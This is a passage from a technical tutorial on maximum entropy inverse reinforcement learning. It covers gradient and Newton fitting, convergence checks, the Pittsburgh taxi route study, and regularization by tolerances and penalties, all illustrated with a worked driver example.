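where α is the step size. The gradient of the log-likelihood, when the two problems coincide, is demonstrated minus model, and to raise the likelihood we add it. The update is the same. If the model drives too few main-road miles, the weight on miles goes up.

Papers differ in the sign they give the gradient of the dual. Gleave and Toyer use model minus demonstrated, and the 2010 paper by Ziebart and colleagues uses the reverse. A program that takes the gradient from one paper and the update direction from the other moves away from the solution. In the driver example, the weight would go from 0 to −0.429, and the gap between the model's mileage and the recorded mileage would grow from 0.429 to 0.706.

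With random transitions and few trips, the gradient of the log-likelihood differs from that of the dual. It is the sum of feature advantages over the recorded actions, averaged over trips. For the seven trips in the world where roadworks close route C on half of all days, a gradient step from θ = 0 raises the weight in proportion to 0.696 under the dual and 0.518 under the likelihood. The difference is 5/7 × 0.25, because on five of the seven trips the driver found C open, which raised her expected mileage by a quarter of a mile.

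### Two passes and a step

The algorithm computes m once from the demonstrations, starts from some θ, often zero, and repeats four operations.

1. Backward pass: compute the soft values from the last move to the first, and from them the policy.
2. Forward pass: compute the probability d_t(s) of being in each state at each move, from d_{t+1}(s′) = Σ_{s,a} d_t(s) π_t(a | s) P(s′ | s, a), beginning with the known starting probabilities.
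3. Add up d_t(s) π_t(a | s) φ(s, a) over moves, states and actions to get m_θ.
4. Move the weights by α (m − m_θ).

Each pass goes through every combination of state, action and possible next state once per move. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 moves, that is at most 8,000 multiplications. In a road network each turn leads to one road segment, so the number of multiplications grows with the number of possible turns in the network and the length of the trip.

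In the driver's first round, θ = 0. The backward pass gives soft values of ln 2 at the junction and ln 3 at the start, so under the model she turns right with probability 2/3 and takes C at the junction with probability 1/2. The forward pass then shows that she reaches the junction on 2/3 of trips and takes B and C on 1/3 each. The model's mean is 1 mile, so the mismatch with the observed mean is 10/7 − 1 = 0.429. With a step size of 1, the new weight is 0.429.

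| Round | θ | P(right) | P(C at the junction) | Mean miles | Mismatch m − m_θ | Dual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.429 | 1.099 |
| 2 | 0.429 | 0.796 | 0.606 | 1.277 | 0.151 | 0.975 |
| 3 | 0.580 | 0.833 | 0.641 | 1.366 | 0.062 | 0.959 |
| 4 | 0.642 | 0.846 | 0.655 | 1.401 | 0.028 | 0.956 |
| Limit | 0.693 | 0.857 | 0.667 | 1.429 | 0 | 0.956 |

By the fourth round, the loss matches its minimum to three decimal places, but the weight is still 7 percent too low. The loss is nearly flat near its minimum, so the feature mismatch is a better stopping criterion than the change in the loss.

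Exponentials of large rewards overflow. The largest number in standard double precision is about e^709, and a long trip with a reward of 1 per move can exceed it. Snoswell and colleagues recommend storing logarithms and subtracting the largest term c before exponentiating, using log Σ exp(x) = c + log Σ exp(x − c). Treating each trip length separately makes the amount of computation grow with the square of the longest trip's length, so they add a dummy state where finished trips wait with zero reward. On small grid problems, this made the computation 10 to 100 times faster.

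The backward and forward passes must describe the same model. The 2008 algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues weights paths by their transition probabilities in the backward pass, but uses the plain transition probabilities in the forward pass. In the roadworks example at θ = ln 2, the 2008 path model has a mean of 1.20 miles, but this forward pass gives 1.07. Snoswell and colleagues showed that the published gradients, including those in a 2010 update of the paper, were approximate, and wrote an exact version.

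They compared the versions on Frozen Lake, a 16-square grid game in which the agent can slip on ice. They measured how much value the agent loses, summed over starting squares, by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. The average loss was 55 for the exact version and 634 and 597 for the two published ones. Their gradient is exact for the 2008 path model, but that model still treats random outcomes as if the agent could influence them. The causal entropy algorithm of 2010 does not have this inconsistency, because both its passes use the plain transition probabilities.

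### Curvature

The second derivative of g determines how fast the search converges and how large a step is safe. We find it by differentiating m_θ, the average feature count over trajectories. Transition probabilities do not depend on θ, so the derivative of a trajectory's log probability is the sum of its feature advantages, Z = Σ A_t(s_t, a_t). The derivative of m_θ is therefore the average over trajectories of the product of feature count and Z.

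The feature count itself splits into the constant m_θ, the sum Z, and a part due to lucky or unlucky transitions. Z has mean zero and is uncorrelated with the luck, so only Z times Z remains. Advantages on different moves are uncorrelated too, which gives the formula of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour at temperature 1:

∇²g(θ) = E[Σ A_t(s_t, a_t) A_t(s_t, a_t)ᵀ],

where the average is over the soft-optimal policy's own trajectories and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that each product is a matrix with one row and one column per feature. At temperature β, the matrix is divided by β.

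At the driver's optimum, turning left has a feature advantage of −10/7 and turning right has 5/3 − 10/7 = 5/21. At the junction, B has −2/3 and C has 1/3. The first move contributes 1/7 × (10/7)² + 6/7 × (5/21)² = 50/147, and the second move contributes 6/7 × (1/3 × 4/9 + 2/3 × 1/9) = 28/147. The total is 78/147 = 26/49, or about 0.53. In a deterministic world this total equals the variance of the mileage, which here is 18/7 − (10/7)² = 26/49.

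With random transitions, the curvature is smaller than the variance of the counts, because chance adds to the variance but gives the agent no additional choices. At the roadworks estimate of 2.49, the mileage has variance 0.29 and the curvature is 0.08. If no action changes the expected count of some combination of features, the curvature in that direction is zero and the loss does not determine that combination's weight.

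### A safe step

If the curvature of the loss never exceeds L, a gradient descent step of size α lowers the loss by at least α(1 − αL/2) times the squared length of the gradient. Any α between 0 and 2/L lowers the loss, and α = 1/L gives the largest guaranteed decrease.

The range of the feature counts bounds L. The curvature is at most the variance of the count, which is at most R²/4 if the count lies in an interval of width R. The driver's mileage lies between 0 and 2, so L = 1 and a step size of 1 is safe. The first step was guaranteed a decrease of at least 0.429²/2 = 0.092, and the actual decrease was 0.123. With several features, we can take L = R² if all the count vectors lie within a distance R of some point. At temperature β, both bounds are divided by β.

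These bounds can be far too conservative. The driver's curvature is largest at θ = 0, where it equals 2/3, so any step size below 3 is safe for her. The bound also depends on units. If the observer records meters instead of miles, R is about 1,609 times larger and the safe step is about 2.6 million times smaller. Features with different units make the loss steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, so no single step size suits them all. Rescaling every feature to a similar range before fitting takes very little computation.

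Near the optimum, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − αc, where c is the curvature. For the driver that factor is 23/49, so each step removes a little more than half of the error. At the roadworks optimum, with a step size of 1, each step removes only 8 percent.

### Newton steps and their relatives

Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature, or multiplies it by the inverse of the curvature matrix when there are several features. Starting from zero, the driver's weight goes to (3/7)/(2/3) = 0.643, then 0.6924, then 0.6931, the last of which is correct to four decimals. A feature's units don't affect the method's progress, because rescaling the feature changes the gradient and the curvature in ways that cancel.

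Newton's method can fail badly from a poor starting point. At θ = −3 the driver almost always takes A, so the curvature is only 0.054 and the Newton step is 25.5, which takes the weight to 22.5. There she almost always takes C and the curvature is nearly zero, so the next step takes the weight to about −3 billion.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a property called pseudo-self-concordance, which limits how fast the curvature can change. The third derivative of g is the average of Z³ (at temperature 1), so its size is at most the largest size of Z times the second derivative. For the driver, Z is her mileage minus the model's mean and never exceeds 2 in size, so moving the weight by 1/2 changes the curvature by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. A Newton step is therefore a reasonable guide when it is shorter than 1/2, but not when it is 25. The usual safeguard is to halve the step until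 the loss falls by a reasonable amount.

Computing the matrix also takes more work, because the backward pass must carry expected counts for every feature to find the feature advantages. With 22 features, it does roughly 22 times the work. Quasi-Newton methods avoid this by estimating the curvature from the change in the gradient between rounds. The driver's first step changed the mismatch by 0.277 over a distance of 0.429, which gives an estimated curvature of 0.647. Dividing the second mismatch by this estimate brings the weight to 0.662 after the second step, compared with 0.580 for plain descent. Snoswell and colleagues used L-BFGS-B, a quasi-Newton method that keeps only the last few gradients and allows limits on the weights.

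In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues chose exponentiated gradient steps, which multiply each weight instead of adding to it:

θ ← θ exp(α (m − m_θ)).

A driver's weight that starts at 0.1 goes to 0.144 and then 0.200, so weights near zero change slowly. Multiplicative updates cannot change a weight's sign, so a modeler who does not know the sign fits the difference between two positive weights. The method works well when only a few of many features matter. Ziebart and colleagues ran it online, updating after individual examples instead of after the whole dataset, and noted that the method acts somewhat like a penalty on the size of the weights.

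For a linear reward with a few dozen features, a quasi-Newton method is the sensible default if the backward pass is fast enough to run repeatedly. Exact Newton steps are worth the extra computation when the modeler needs the curvature anyway, for example to judge how precisely the data determine each weight.

### How to tell that a fit is wrong

The simplest test compares the gradient with a finite difference. It changes one weight by a small amount h in each direction, recomputes the loss, and divides the difference between the two losses by 2h. At θ = 1, the driver's gradient is 0.1466. With h = 0.1 the finite difference is 0.1461, and with h = 0.01 it agrees with the gradient to four decimals. The test catches a wrong sign or a forward pass that does not match the backward one. It would have exposed the 2008 algorithm's missing 0.13 miles in the roadworks example. It cannot detect an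 error that the loss and the gradient share, such as wrong transition probabilities.

A test that covers more of the program is to choose some weights, compute their soft-optimal policy, and run the fit with that policy's exact feature expectation as m. The fit should return the same weights, or others that produce the same policy. The test can then be repeated with m estimated from simulated trips. For the driver, the typical error is about 1.37/√n for n trips, or about 0.05 with 700 trips. An error that does not shrink as n grows points to a mistake in the program.

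Tests with simulated demonstrators can mislead. Snoswell and colleagues took their demonstrations from an optimal policy and found that the learned reward improved with more demonstrations in three test problems. In Frozen Lake, the error leveled off above zero. Even the optimal policy fell through the ice in about 18 percent of games, and when they kept only the successful games, the error went to zero. Modelers should not filter real data this way, because dropping the failures makes the outcomes look luckier than they were.

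After fitting, check the mismatch for each feature. There are several reasons why one might remain:

- The step is too large. With a step size of 4, the driver's weight ends up alternating between about 0.28 and 1.26.
- No policy can achieve the demonstrated average, or only a policy that never takes some action. The weights then keep growing while the loss levels off or falls without limit.
- The program maximized the sampled likelihood in a world with random transitions. At the roadworks estimate of 1.05, a mismatch of 0.27 miles remains, and it is correct.

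A mismatch of zero shows only that the program's own policy matches the demonstrations, so the fit can still be wrong. If the planner applies the softmax to ordinary values and leaves out future entropy, the search stops at θ = 0.84, where that policy drives 10/7 miles on average. The slope of the true dual loss there is 0.07, so a finite difference of a correctly computed loss would reveal the error.

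Stopping the planner too early causes similar errors. In infinite-horizon problems, soft values come from repeating the recursion until it converges, and stopping before then biases the gradient in the same direction every time, so averaging more rounds does not help. A useful check is to rerun the last few rounds with a much stricter tolerance and see whether the weights change.

If the state space is too large for a forward pass, the program can estimate m_θ by simulating trips. The estimate is noisy but unbiased. With 100 simulated trips per round, the driver's mean has a standard error of about 0.07 miles, more than the 0.062 mismatch in the third round. At a step size of 1, the weight keeps fluctuating around its optimum with a standard deviation of about 0.08. Reducing the step size to 0.1 lowers the standard deviation to 0.02 but slows progress.

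### Solvers that avoid planning at every step

Each round of the fitting methods so far solves the decision process again, which takes little computation for a driver with three routes but a lot for a robot. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes the computational burden of Rust's nested fixed point method to the size of the grid. Just 10 grid points in each of six dimensions give a million states. The note also describes a 2012 alternative by Su and Judd, who treat the soft values as unknowns alongside θ and impose the recursion as a constraint, so the solver does not need exact soft values until it finishes.

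Another approach is to update the policy only partly before each change in the weights. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, alternate one improvement of the policy with one step on the reward. They evaluate the current policy, apply a softmax to the result, simulate one trip from the new policy, and compare it with one trip from the expert. Applying this to the driver, with exact averages instead of single trips, gives weights of 0, 0.429, 0.586 and 0.645, almost the same path as before. The start's value is one round behind the weight, but this makes less difference as the weight settles.

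If the weights change faster than the policy can adapt, the gradient is computed from an outdated policy. Zeng and colleagues therefore make the reward steps small enough for the policy to keep up. They prove that the number of updates needed to bring the average squared length of the gradient down to about ε grows at most like 1/ε², even when the reward is non-linear. With a linear reward, their objective is concave, so a point with zero gradient is the global solution. That objective is an average over the expert's true distribution, and the transition residuals cancel in this average.

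According to *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025), step sizes chosen by rule of thumb cannot ensure that every update improves the fit. Its single-loop method limits how far the reward can move in each update. The safe step above addresses the same concern, but nobody can compute L in this setting.

Other solvers do without a reward loop. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from the fact that the policy formula links rewards, soft values and action probabilities. In its simplest form, the modeler sets the reward of one reference action in each state to zero. The formula then gives

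V_t(s) = −log π_t(a₀ | s) + E[V_{t+1}(s′) | s, a₀],

where a₀ is the reference action. A classifier estimates the action probabilities from the record, and regressions estimate the expected next values. Once the values are known, the formula gives the reward of every other action.

We can check this on the driver's fitted policy, with left and B as reference actions. The junction has value −ln(1/3) = ln 3, so C has reward ln(2/3) + ln 3 = ln 2. The start has value ln 7, so turning right has reward ln(6/7) + ln 7 − ln 3 = ln 2. Routes A, B and C therefore earn 0, ln 2 and 2 ln 2 in total, as they do under the linear reward. We could not use the raw record instead, because the driver never took B and the logarithm of zero is infinite. The classifier has to give B a positive probability, and the recovered rewards depend heavily on that probability.

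*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) reviews several older shortcuts that gave up accuracy in the reward. IQ-Learn (2021) fits the soft action values directly, but those values need not satisfy the recursion exactly, so the reward computed from them is imprecise. f-IRL handles only rewards that depend on the state, and its single-loop version has no convergence guarantee. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) aims to eliminate the alternation between reward and policy by recovering value functions one after another.

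The two exact passes remain the better choice for the problems feature matching was designed for, which have known transitions and a manageable number of states. They give the true gradient of a convex loss, and the checks above apply to them directly.

### The Pittsburgh taxi study

The 2008 study by Ziebart and colleagues is a useful example of a complete fit. They recorded more than 3,000 hours of driving by 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks. GPS points are sparse and noisy, so they placed each trace on the road network with a particle filter, which tracks many candidate positions at once. They then cut the traces at long stops, which gave about 13,000 trips. They discarded about 30 percent as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403 trips.

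The road network had over 300,000 segments and 900,000 possible turns, and all destinations shared one set of 22 weights. Training normalized over a fixed class of reasonably good paths instead of all paths. This saved time and excluded most loops, but it also made the fitted weights depend on which paths were in the class.

They compared the model with maximum margin planning, the action-based model (a step-by-step softmax over ordinary values), and a model that always predicted the fastest route. They tested both the action-based model's most likely route and the route with the lowest learned cost.

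| Model | Average distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% shared | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Ziebart and colleagues report that the maximum entropy model's advantage was statistically significant on every measure. In shared distance, it beat maximum margin planning by 3.5 percentage points, but beat the lowest-cost route from the action-based model by only about one point. On the stricter measure, it led that model by 2.2 points, or about 165 of the 7,403 trips. Much of the improvement over the fastest route therefore came from learning a cost function at all, and a smaller part from normalizing over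 whole paths.

The log probabilities differ more, but it is unclear which trips they were computed on. The authors describe them in the text as averages over the training paths, while the table caption refers to withheld paths. With 22 weights and about 1,850 training trips, overfitting is unlikely to explain a gap of 1.06, but only withheld trips would test that. Maximum margin planning has no entry because it does not assign probabilities to routes.

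Ziebart and colleagues tested how well the model predicts routes, since nobody knows the drivers' true costs. The learned costs are at least plausible. When converted to seconds by assuming 65 miles per hour on interstates, they include a penalty of 1.4 seconds for each road segment, which discourages routes made of many short streets.

Snoswell and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Porto, Portugal, with 292,604 road segments, 14 features and 13,551 training trips. Training took about eight hours on a 24-core machine. Their exact algorithm predicted held-out routes better than always choosing the shortest path. The published 2008 algorithm did far worse, and its predictions shared only about a tenth as much distance with the held-out routes as the shortest paths did. This seems to conflict with the Pittsburgh table, but the Pittsburgh model considered only reasonably good paths, which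 may have limited the harm from the approximation.

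## Relaxing the match: tolerances and penalties

For some records of demonstrations, no finite weights make the model's feature counts equal the demonstrator's, so a gradient search for the weights never converges. The usual fix is to require only that the two sets of counts be close. Each definition of "close" adds a different penalty on the weights to the dual loss.

### Two records that exact matching cannot handle

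If all seven of the driver's trips use route C, the dual loss is ln(1 + exp(−θ) + exp(−2θ)), which keeps falling toward zero as θ grows. The slope shrinks roughly like exp(−θ), so the search slows but never stops. With a step size of 1, the weight is about 6.9 after 1,000 rounds and 13.8 after a million, so the reported weight depends mostly on when the program stopped. Seven trips are also weak evidence that the driver always takes C, since a driver who takes it with probability 0.9 would take it seven times in a row 48 percent of the time.

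Chance causes a different failure. Consider an agent with a single available action, which reaches a goal half the time. The feature is 1 if the trip reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, and 7 of 10 recorded trips succeed. Every policy has a feature expectation of 0.5, so none matches 0.7. The soft value at the start is θ/2, because there is no choice and therefore no entropy, and the dual loss is

g(θ) = 0.5θ − 0.7θ = −0.2θ.

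This line has no minimum, whereas the action likelihood is flat. The agent had only one action available, so each action has probability 1 and the negative log-likelihood is zero at every θ. The transition residuals, which average 0.2θ, account for the difference.

More data makes an exact match less likely. Ten trips contain exactly five successes with probability 0.25, while 1,000 trips contain exactly 500 with probability 0.025. The average gets closer to 0.5, but unless it equals 0.5, the dual loss still has a slope and no minimum.

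Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, met these problems when they used recorded sightings to estimate where bird species live. Such records often contain a hundred sightings or fewer. Some of the model's features indicate whether a variable such as temperature exceeds a threshold. A model that matches the average of every such feature gives zero probability to any temperature at which nobody saw the bird. The paper also points out that sample averages almost never equal true expectations, so the true distribution fails the constraints.

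### A tolerance on each feature count

Let u be the mismatch, the policy's feature expectation minus the demonstrated average m. Instead of u = 0, we require |u_k| ≤ ε_k for each feature k. If we treat u as a variable of its own, the problem is to maximize H(π) subject to E_π[Σ φ] − m = u and the limits on u. The Lagrangian is

H(π) + θ·(E_π[Σ φ] − m) − θ·u.

Maximizing over the policy gives g(θ), as before. Maximizing −θ·u over the allowed mismatches pushes each u_k to the edge of its range, on the side opposite in sign to θ_k, and adds ε_k|θ_k|. The dual problem is therefore to

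minimize g(θ) + Σ ε_k |θ_k|.

For the seven trips on C with a tolerance of 0.1, the slope of this function is zero where the model's mean is 1.9 miles. With x = exp(θ), this gives x² − 9x − 19 = 0, so x = 10.77 and the weight θ is 2.38. The model then takes C with probability 0.91. A tolerance of 0.01 gives a weight of 4.61. We can infer from the trips alone only that the weight is large, because its size depends on the tolerance.

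On her original record, with a mean of 10/7 miles, a tolerance of 0.1 lowers the weight from 0.69 to 0.51. A tolerance of 0.429 or more makes the weight exactly zero, because the equal-probability model's mean is already within that distance of the record's. With many features, a tolerance gives zero weight to those whose averages the rest of the model already matches to within the tolerance.

The lucky trips need a larger tolerance because their penalized loss, −0.2θ + ε|θ|, still falls without limit if ε is below 0.2. At exactly 0.2, every θ ≥ 0 is a minimizer, and above 0.2 the only minimizer is zero. In general, a finite solution exists whenever some policy comes strictly within the tolerance on every feature. The Lagrangian at that policy is a lower bound on g(θ), and the penalty grows faster than this bound can fall.

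The absolute value is not differentiable at zero, which causes problems for ordinary gradient methods. A simple fix is to write θ_k = a_k − b_k with both parts non-negative and replace |θ_k| by a_k + b_k. The gradient is then m_θ − m + ε with respect to a and m − m_θ + ε with respect to b, and a quasi-Newton method that accepts bounds on its variables can solve the resulting problem.

A tolerance can also apply on one side only. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) starts from a known reward and infers what a demonstrator avoids, such as driving too fast in heavy traffic. Each feature has one non-negative multiplier, which penalizes that feature, and the program resets any negative value to zero. The paper's printed gradient gives the tolerance α the wrong sign. Allowing the policy's count to exceed the demonstrator's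 by up to α requires +α, but the printed −α holds the policy's count α below the demonstrator's.

### Distance limits and squared penalties

We can instead limit the length of the whole mismatch vector, ‖u‖ ≤ ε. Only the maximization over u changes. The maximum of −θ·u is now ε‖θ‖, reached when u has length ε and points opposite to θ, so the dual loss becomes g(θ) + ε‖θ‖. With one feature, this is the same as the tolerance above.

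A squared penalty sets no limit and charges for every deviation. The problem becomes

maximize H(π) − ‖u‖²/(2α),

where a larger α makes deviations cheaper. The maximum of −θ·u − ‖u‖²/(2α) is at u = −αθ, and its value is α‖θ‖²/2. The dual loss is therefore g(θ) + α‖θ‖²/2, and the remaining mismatch is always proportional to the weights.

For the seven trips on C with α = 0.1, the model's mean plus 0.1θ must equal 2, which gives θ = 1.82 and a mean of 1.82 miles. The square eventually outgrows any decrease in g, so a squared penalty always gives a finite solution, and only one. This is a drawback for the lucky trips, where the penalized loss −0.2θ + αθ²/2 is lowest at θ = 0.2/α, or 2 when α = 0.1. The fit assigns the agent a strong preference for the goal even though the agent never made a choice, and halving α doubles that preference. The error is harmless while only one action exists, but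 it would matter if someone used the reward to predict behavior where the agent has a choice.

Dudík and colleagues show that the length penalty and the squared penalty produce the same set of solutions as their strengths vary. If a squared penalty with strength α gives the solution θ, a tolerance of α‖θ‖ gives the same solution. In the route C example, α = 0.1 gives the same fit as a tolerance of 0.18. A modeler who chooses the strength by testing on withheld trips can therefore use the squared penalty, which is smooth.

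### The general rule

Each derivation maximized −θ·u minus the price of the mismatch. Write U(u) for any convex price, with an infinite price for forbidden mismatches. The term that joins the dual loss is

U*(−θ), where U*(y) = max over u of [y·u − U(u)].

The function U* is the convex conjugate of U. For each slope y, it gives the greatest height of the line y·u above the graph of U. If the penalty is the same for u and −u, the minus sign makes no difference.

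| Requirement on the mismatch u | Term added to the dual loss |
|---|---|
| u must be zero | none |
| each u_k within ε_k of zero | sum of ε_k times the size of θ_k |
| length of u at most ε | ε times the length of θ |
| price of (length of u)²/(2α) | α/2 times the squared length of θ |
| price of B times the length of u | none, but the length of θ may not exceed B |
| no price within ε, squared price beyond it | both of the corresponding terms |

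The fifth row of the table puts a cap on the weights, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do in their statistical analysis. The table shows that this is equivalent to a penalty proportional to the mismatch.

Dudík and colleagues prove that, for distributions over a finite set, the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimal value, and the fitted distributions converge to the solution even if the weights grow without bound. The argument carries over to policies because causal entropy is concave in the occupancy measure and the feature counts are linear in it. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues suggested extending the duality analysis in Dudík and Schapire's *Maximum Entropy Distribution Estimation with Generalized Regularization* to the causal setting.

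The next table applies the rules to both difficult records.

| Relaxation | Seven trips on C: weight | Mean miles | Lucky trips: weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | grows forever | approaches 2 | grows forever |
| Tolerance 0.1 | 2.38 | 1.90 | grows forever |
| Tolerance 0.2 | 1.72 | 1.80 | any weight from 0 up |
| Squared penalty, α = 0.1 | 1.82 | 1.82 | 2 |
| Tolerance 0.1 and squared penalty, α = 0.1 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1 |
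| Weight capped at 2 | 2 | 1.85 | 2 |

### Penalties as prior beliefs

When the dual loss is a negative log-likelihood, a penalty can also be read as a Bayesian prior over the weights. Minimizing the average loss over N trips plus the penalty is the same as maximizing the likelihood times exp(−N × penalty), where the exponential factor acts as the prior. The penalty ε|θ| corresponds to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. The squared penalty corresponds to a normal prior with variance 1/(Nα), so seven trips and α = 0.1 give a standard deviation of 1.2.

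The two readings imply different scaling with the sample size N. A fixed prior implies a penalty that shrinks like 1/N, whereas a tolerance has to cover the typical error of an average, which shrinks like 1/√N. Setting tolerances by the sampling error therefore amounts to using a prior that tightens around zero as the data grow.

The Bayesian reading fails when transitions are random. For the ten lucky trips, exp(−N g(θ)) equals exp(2θ), which exceeds 1 for any positive θ and so cannot be a probability of the recorded actions. The true likelihood does not depend on θ, so under a normal prior centered on zero the most probable weight is zero, while the penalized dual gives 2.

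### Taking the luck out of the counts

A penalty reduces the effect of chance transitions on the fit, but the observed feature counts still reflect them. To avoid this, a modeler can estimate the demonstrator's action probabilities from the record, use the known transition probabilities to compute the expected feature counts under that policy, and use those as m.

In the goal example, the estimated policy is the single action, its expectation is 0.5, and the dual loss is zero at every θ. The dual loss, like the likelihood, now shows that the record contains no information about the reward.

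In the world where roadworks close route C on half of all days, the driver turned right on five of seven trips and found C open each time. Exact matching gave a weight of 2.49, and a tolerance of 0.1 lowers it only to 1.71. The estimated policy turns right with probability 5/7 and takes C whenever it is open, which averages 5/7 × 1.5, or 1.07 miles. Matching that average gives a weight of 0.79. The maximum likelihood estimate is higher, at 1.05, because it counts all five choices of C at an open junction, while matching the policy's average counts them as only 2.5, the number of open days expected from five right turns.

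The method needs action probabilities for every state that the estimated policy can reach, including states that the recorded trips missed by chance. The closed junction had only one option, so the modeler didn't have to guess. In a large road network the modeler would often have to guess, even though predicting the demonstrator's choices in unvisited states is much of what inverse reinforcement learning is supposed to do.

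### How large a tolerance

A tolerance should be wide enough to contain the error in the recorded averages. Hoeffding's inequality bounds that error without assuming anything about the distribution except its range. If the count of one feature lies in an interval of width R, the average over N independent trips differs from its expectation by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2Nε²/R²).

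With K features, we allow each a probability δ/K of exceeding its tolerance, so the probability that any of them does is at most δ. Solving for ε gives

ε = R √(ln(2K/δ) / (2N)).

With δ = 0.05, the ten trips toward the goal give a tolerance of 0.43, which is more than enough to set the weight to zero. The driver's mileage has a range of 2, so 700 trips give a tolerance of about 0.10 miles.

The tolerance depends on the number of features only through a logarithm. Going from one feature to the 22 in the Pittsburgh taxi study multiplies the tolerance by 1.36, and going from one to a million would multiply it by 2.2. Halving the tolerance takes four times as many trips.

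Dudík and colleagues use this choice to bound how much worse the fitted model can be than any other model of the same form. Let g_true be the dual loss computed with the demonstrator's true feature expectation, and let P(θ) = Σ ε_k|θ_k|. If every recorded average lies within its tolerance, g and g_true differ by at most P(θ) at each θ. For the fitted weights θ̂ and any other weights θ*,

g_true(θ̂) ≤ g(θ̂) + P(θ̂) ≤ g(θ*) + P(θ*) ≤ g_true(θ*) + 2P(θ*).

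The middle step holds because θ̂ minimizes the penalized loss. The proof requires only that the loss be linear in the feature averages, so it applies to policies as well. It also covers records with lucky transitions, since Hoeffding's inequality applies whether the randomness comes from the agent or the world. With 700 trips and θ* = ln 2, the driver's fitted loss is at most 0.14 above the loss at θ*. The bound shrinks like 1/√N, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove faster rates under further conditions.

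Dudík and colleagues derive a tolerance of D(1 + √ln(1/δ))/√(2N) for the length of the whole mismatch, where D is the largest distance between two feature vectors. The formula does not include the number of features, but D usually grows with it. With 1,000 trips and 22 features that each range from 0 to 1, the limit on length is 0.29 and the limit on each feature is 0.058. If only one feature matters to the demonstrator, separate limits on each feature give a guarantee about five times tighter. If all 22 matter equally, the two guarantees are nearly the same.

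Hoeffding's inequality often gives tolerances that are far too wide for small samples. With seven trips, the tolerance is 1.03 miles. Even if the driver took C every time, the fitted weight would be zero, although a driver who picks routes with equal probability would produce that record with a probability of only 1 in 2,187. Dudík and colleagues set each tolerance in their experiments to a constant times the feature's sample standard deviation, divided by √N, so features that vary less must match more closely.

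This rule fails on the seven trips on C because their standard deviation is zero, so the tolerance is zero and the weight again grows forever. The version that Dudík and colleagues prove adds small terms that keep the tolerance positive. When there are enough withheld trips, testing on them is the best way to choose the constant.

### What a tolerance costs in reward

If the demonstrator's true weights are w and each of the policy's expected feature counts is within ε_k of the recorded average, the policy's expected reward differs from the recorded average reward by at most Σ ε_k|w_k|. For a driver who loses half a unit of reward per mile, a tolerance of 0.1 miles allows a difference of at most 0.05 per trip. The bound doubles if we compare the policy with the demonstrator's long-run average, because the recorded counts may themselves differ from that average by up to ε_k.

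In the penalized solution, the mismatch usually equals the tolerance, on the side that makes the policy more random. This holds for every feature whose fitted weight is not zero. Under the fitted weights, the policy's average reward is therefore exactly Σ ε_k|θ_k| below the recorded average. In the route C example this is 0.1 × 2.38, or 0.24 per trip. A squared penalty sets no tolerance in advance, and the corresponding shortfall is α‖θ‖², or 0.33 in the same example.

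These bounds require the true reward to be linear in the chosen features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that the expected rewards can then be close even if the two trajectory distributions are not.

### A reference other than equal probability

As the tolerance grows, the fit moves toward the policy at θ = 0. Maximum entropy makes that policy the one with equal route probabilities, which may be a poor guess. A modeler with a better one, such as the average behavior of other drivers, can minimize the relative entropy from the fitted policy to a baseline policy π₀ instead. In the backward recursion, this only adds log π₀(a | s) to the reward, and the soft value becomes

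V_t(s) = log Σ_a π₀(a | s) exp Q_t(s, a).

All the penalties above still apply, and a wide tolerance now returns the baseline.

The baseline changes the inferred weight even when the match is exact. If the driver's baseline splits evenly at each fork, routes A, B and C start with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The weight needed to match 10/7 miles is then 0.97 instead of 0.69, because it has to offset a stronger initial tendency to turn left.

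Snoswell and colleagues derive the 2008 path model with the transition probabilities as its reference. They show that relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a 2011 method by Boularias and colleagues, differs only in multiplying that reference by a baseline policy. If all trajectories have the same length, the 2008 model is the special case in which the baseline policy is uniform.

Both methods treat chance as if the agent could influence it, as the path model did with the roadworks. In the goal example, success has probability 1/2 under the reference, and matching 0.7 gives θ = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. This error is the only reason the unmatchable record now has an exact match. Minimizing relative entropy over action probabilities, with transitions held fixed, avoids the error and leaves the record unmatchable.

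### Penalties on an arbitrary reward

Ho and Ermon apply the conjugate rule to a reward that can take any value in each state and action. They work with costs, which are negative rewards, and subtract a convex penalty ψ(c) on the cost table c from the dual objective, which they maximize. They prove that the resulting policy is the one that

minimizes −H(π) + ψ*(occupancy of π − occupancy of the demonstrator).

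The proof shows that the optimal costs and the optimal policy form a saddle point, where changing either one alone cannot improve its objective. The penalty on the cost therefore determines how the method measures the distance between the learned policy's occupancy measure and the expert's.

A constant penalty forces an exact match of every occupancy. Ho and Ermon reject this for large problems because most occupancies in a finite record are zero, and an exact match would forbid every action missing from the record. At the other extreme, they allow only costs that are linear in the features, with weights of length at most 1. The distance is then the length of the feature mismatch, which Abbeel and Ng's method minimizes. This is the capped-weight row of the table with B = 1. Raising the cap gives matching more importance relative to entropy.

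Restricting the cost function also limits the behavior the method can imitate. If no allowed cost function explains the demonstrations, the fitted policy can do well on every allowed one and still behave quite differently from the demonstrator.

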